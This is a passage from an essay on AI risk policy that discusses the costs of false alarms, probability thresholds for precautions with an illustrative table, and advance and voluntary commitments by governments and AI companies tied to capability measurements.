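Many resilience measures would be worthwhile even if AI progress slowed down. Adopting them early loses almost nothing, so people who expect an acceleration and people who don't can both support them. The disagreement is about costly measures such as limits on training. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probabilities are unreliable, but a government that rejects a precaution is still judging that the danger is too unlikely or too mild to justify the cost. Resilience also helps less against harms that spread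 too fast for a response or are irreversible.

### What false alarms cost

People who act early can waste years of work. A safety researcher who expects AI to automate research within two years will abandon a project that needs five. If automation takes ten years, the five-year project may have been the better choice.

People who act early can also lose credibility, even if they reasoned well. Someone who acts whenever the probability just reaches 10% will see nothing happen nine times out of ten. Observers may conclude that the person is an alarmist, even though a 10% forecast implies that many false alarms. Fire alarms have the same problem. Grace collected posts from people who had ignored alarms in an airport, a hospital and a subway station, including one from someone who expected to ignore a real fire at home because the alarm went off so often.

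C should include this loss. If a precaution costs 1 unit and a false alarm does another unit of damage to public trust, C is 2. With L at 9, the threshold then rises from 10% to about 18%. A forecaster who puts the probability at 27% should still act, but one at 15% no longer should. Publishing the probability with the warning can reduce the damage, because people can then judge the forecaster on many warnings rather than one.

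Acting early can also produce bad rules, since the best measure of AI progress may change. For example, a law that limited only pretraining loss would have missed the gains from reasoning models described in the previous section. Kaplan still considers loss valuable for research because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss could therefore give regulators an earlier warning than benchmark scores, but he thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for what loss misses.

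### Graded responses and commitments made in advance

Some measures fall between doing nothing and halting AI development. The rule for acting sets a different threshold for each measure, because measures differ in cost and in how much damage they could prevent. The numbers in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Measure | Cost if needless (C) | Loss from acting too late (L) | Act above |
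|---|---|---|---|
| Require companies to report how fast their research is speeding up | 0.1 | 4 | 2% |
| Protect models much better against theft | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Halt the training of stronger models | 10 | 15 | 40% |

A forecaster at 4% should support only the reporting requirement, while one at 27% should also support better security but not a halt. If a signal then raised the second forecaster's belief to 63%, they should support the halt as well. The two disagree strongly about what a flat chart means, but they can agree to start with reporting, and the reports would help settle which of them is right.

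Deciding on these steps in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Yudkowsky's essay gives a test of whether someone has good reasons to wait. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, a person who thought it too early to prepare should have a schedule of what to do and when; otherwise, they are probably procrastinating.

A useful commitment specifies the measurement, who will make it, what action will follow and when that action will end. For example, a government could adopt the April 2027 test described earlier, in which the best Claude model should score about 188 on Anthropic's index if the recent pace continues and about 172 if it does not. The government could promise to tighten security rules if an outside evaluator confirms a score above 180, and to let temporary rules lapse if the score is lower. It should also decide what to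 do if Anthropic does not publish a score, so that the company cannot avoid the rule by withholding it.

A voluntary commitment is weaker because the company that made it can change it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. Companies should revise a rule when they learn it measures the wrong thing, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a change improves the rule or weakens it. An independent reviewer could help by applying the old and new rules to the same data and publishing both results.

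Companies can also make commitments that depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic has promised to follow its stricter industry recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed common limits that would also restrain several companies at once, if each adopted them. Such promises make it easier for a company to be cautious, since it would not fall behind its rivals by slowing down. But they take effect only if each company can verify what the others are doing, which would require evaluators inside all of them to make comparable measurements.
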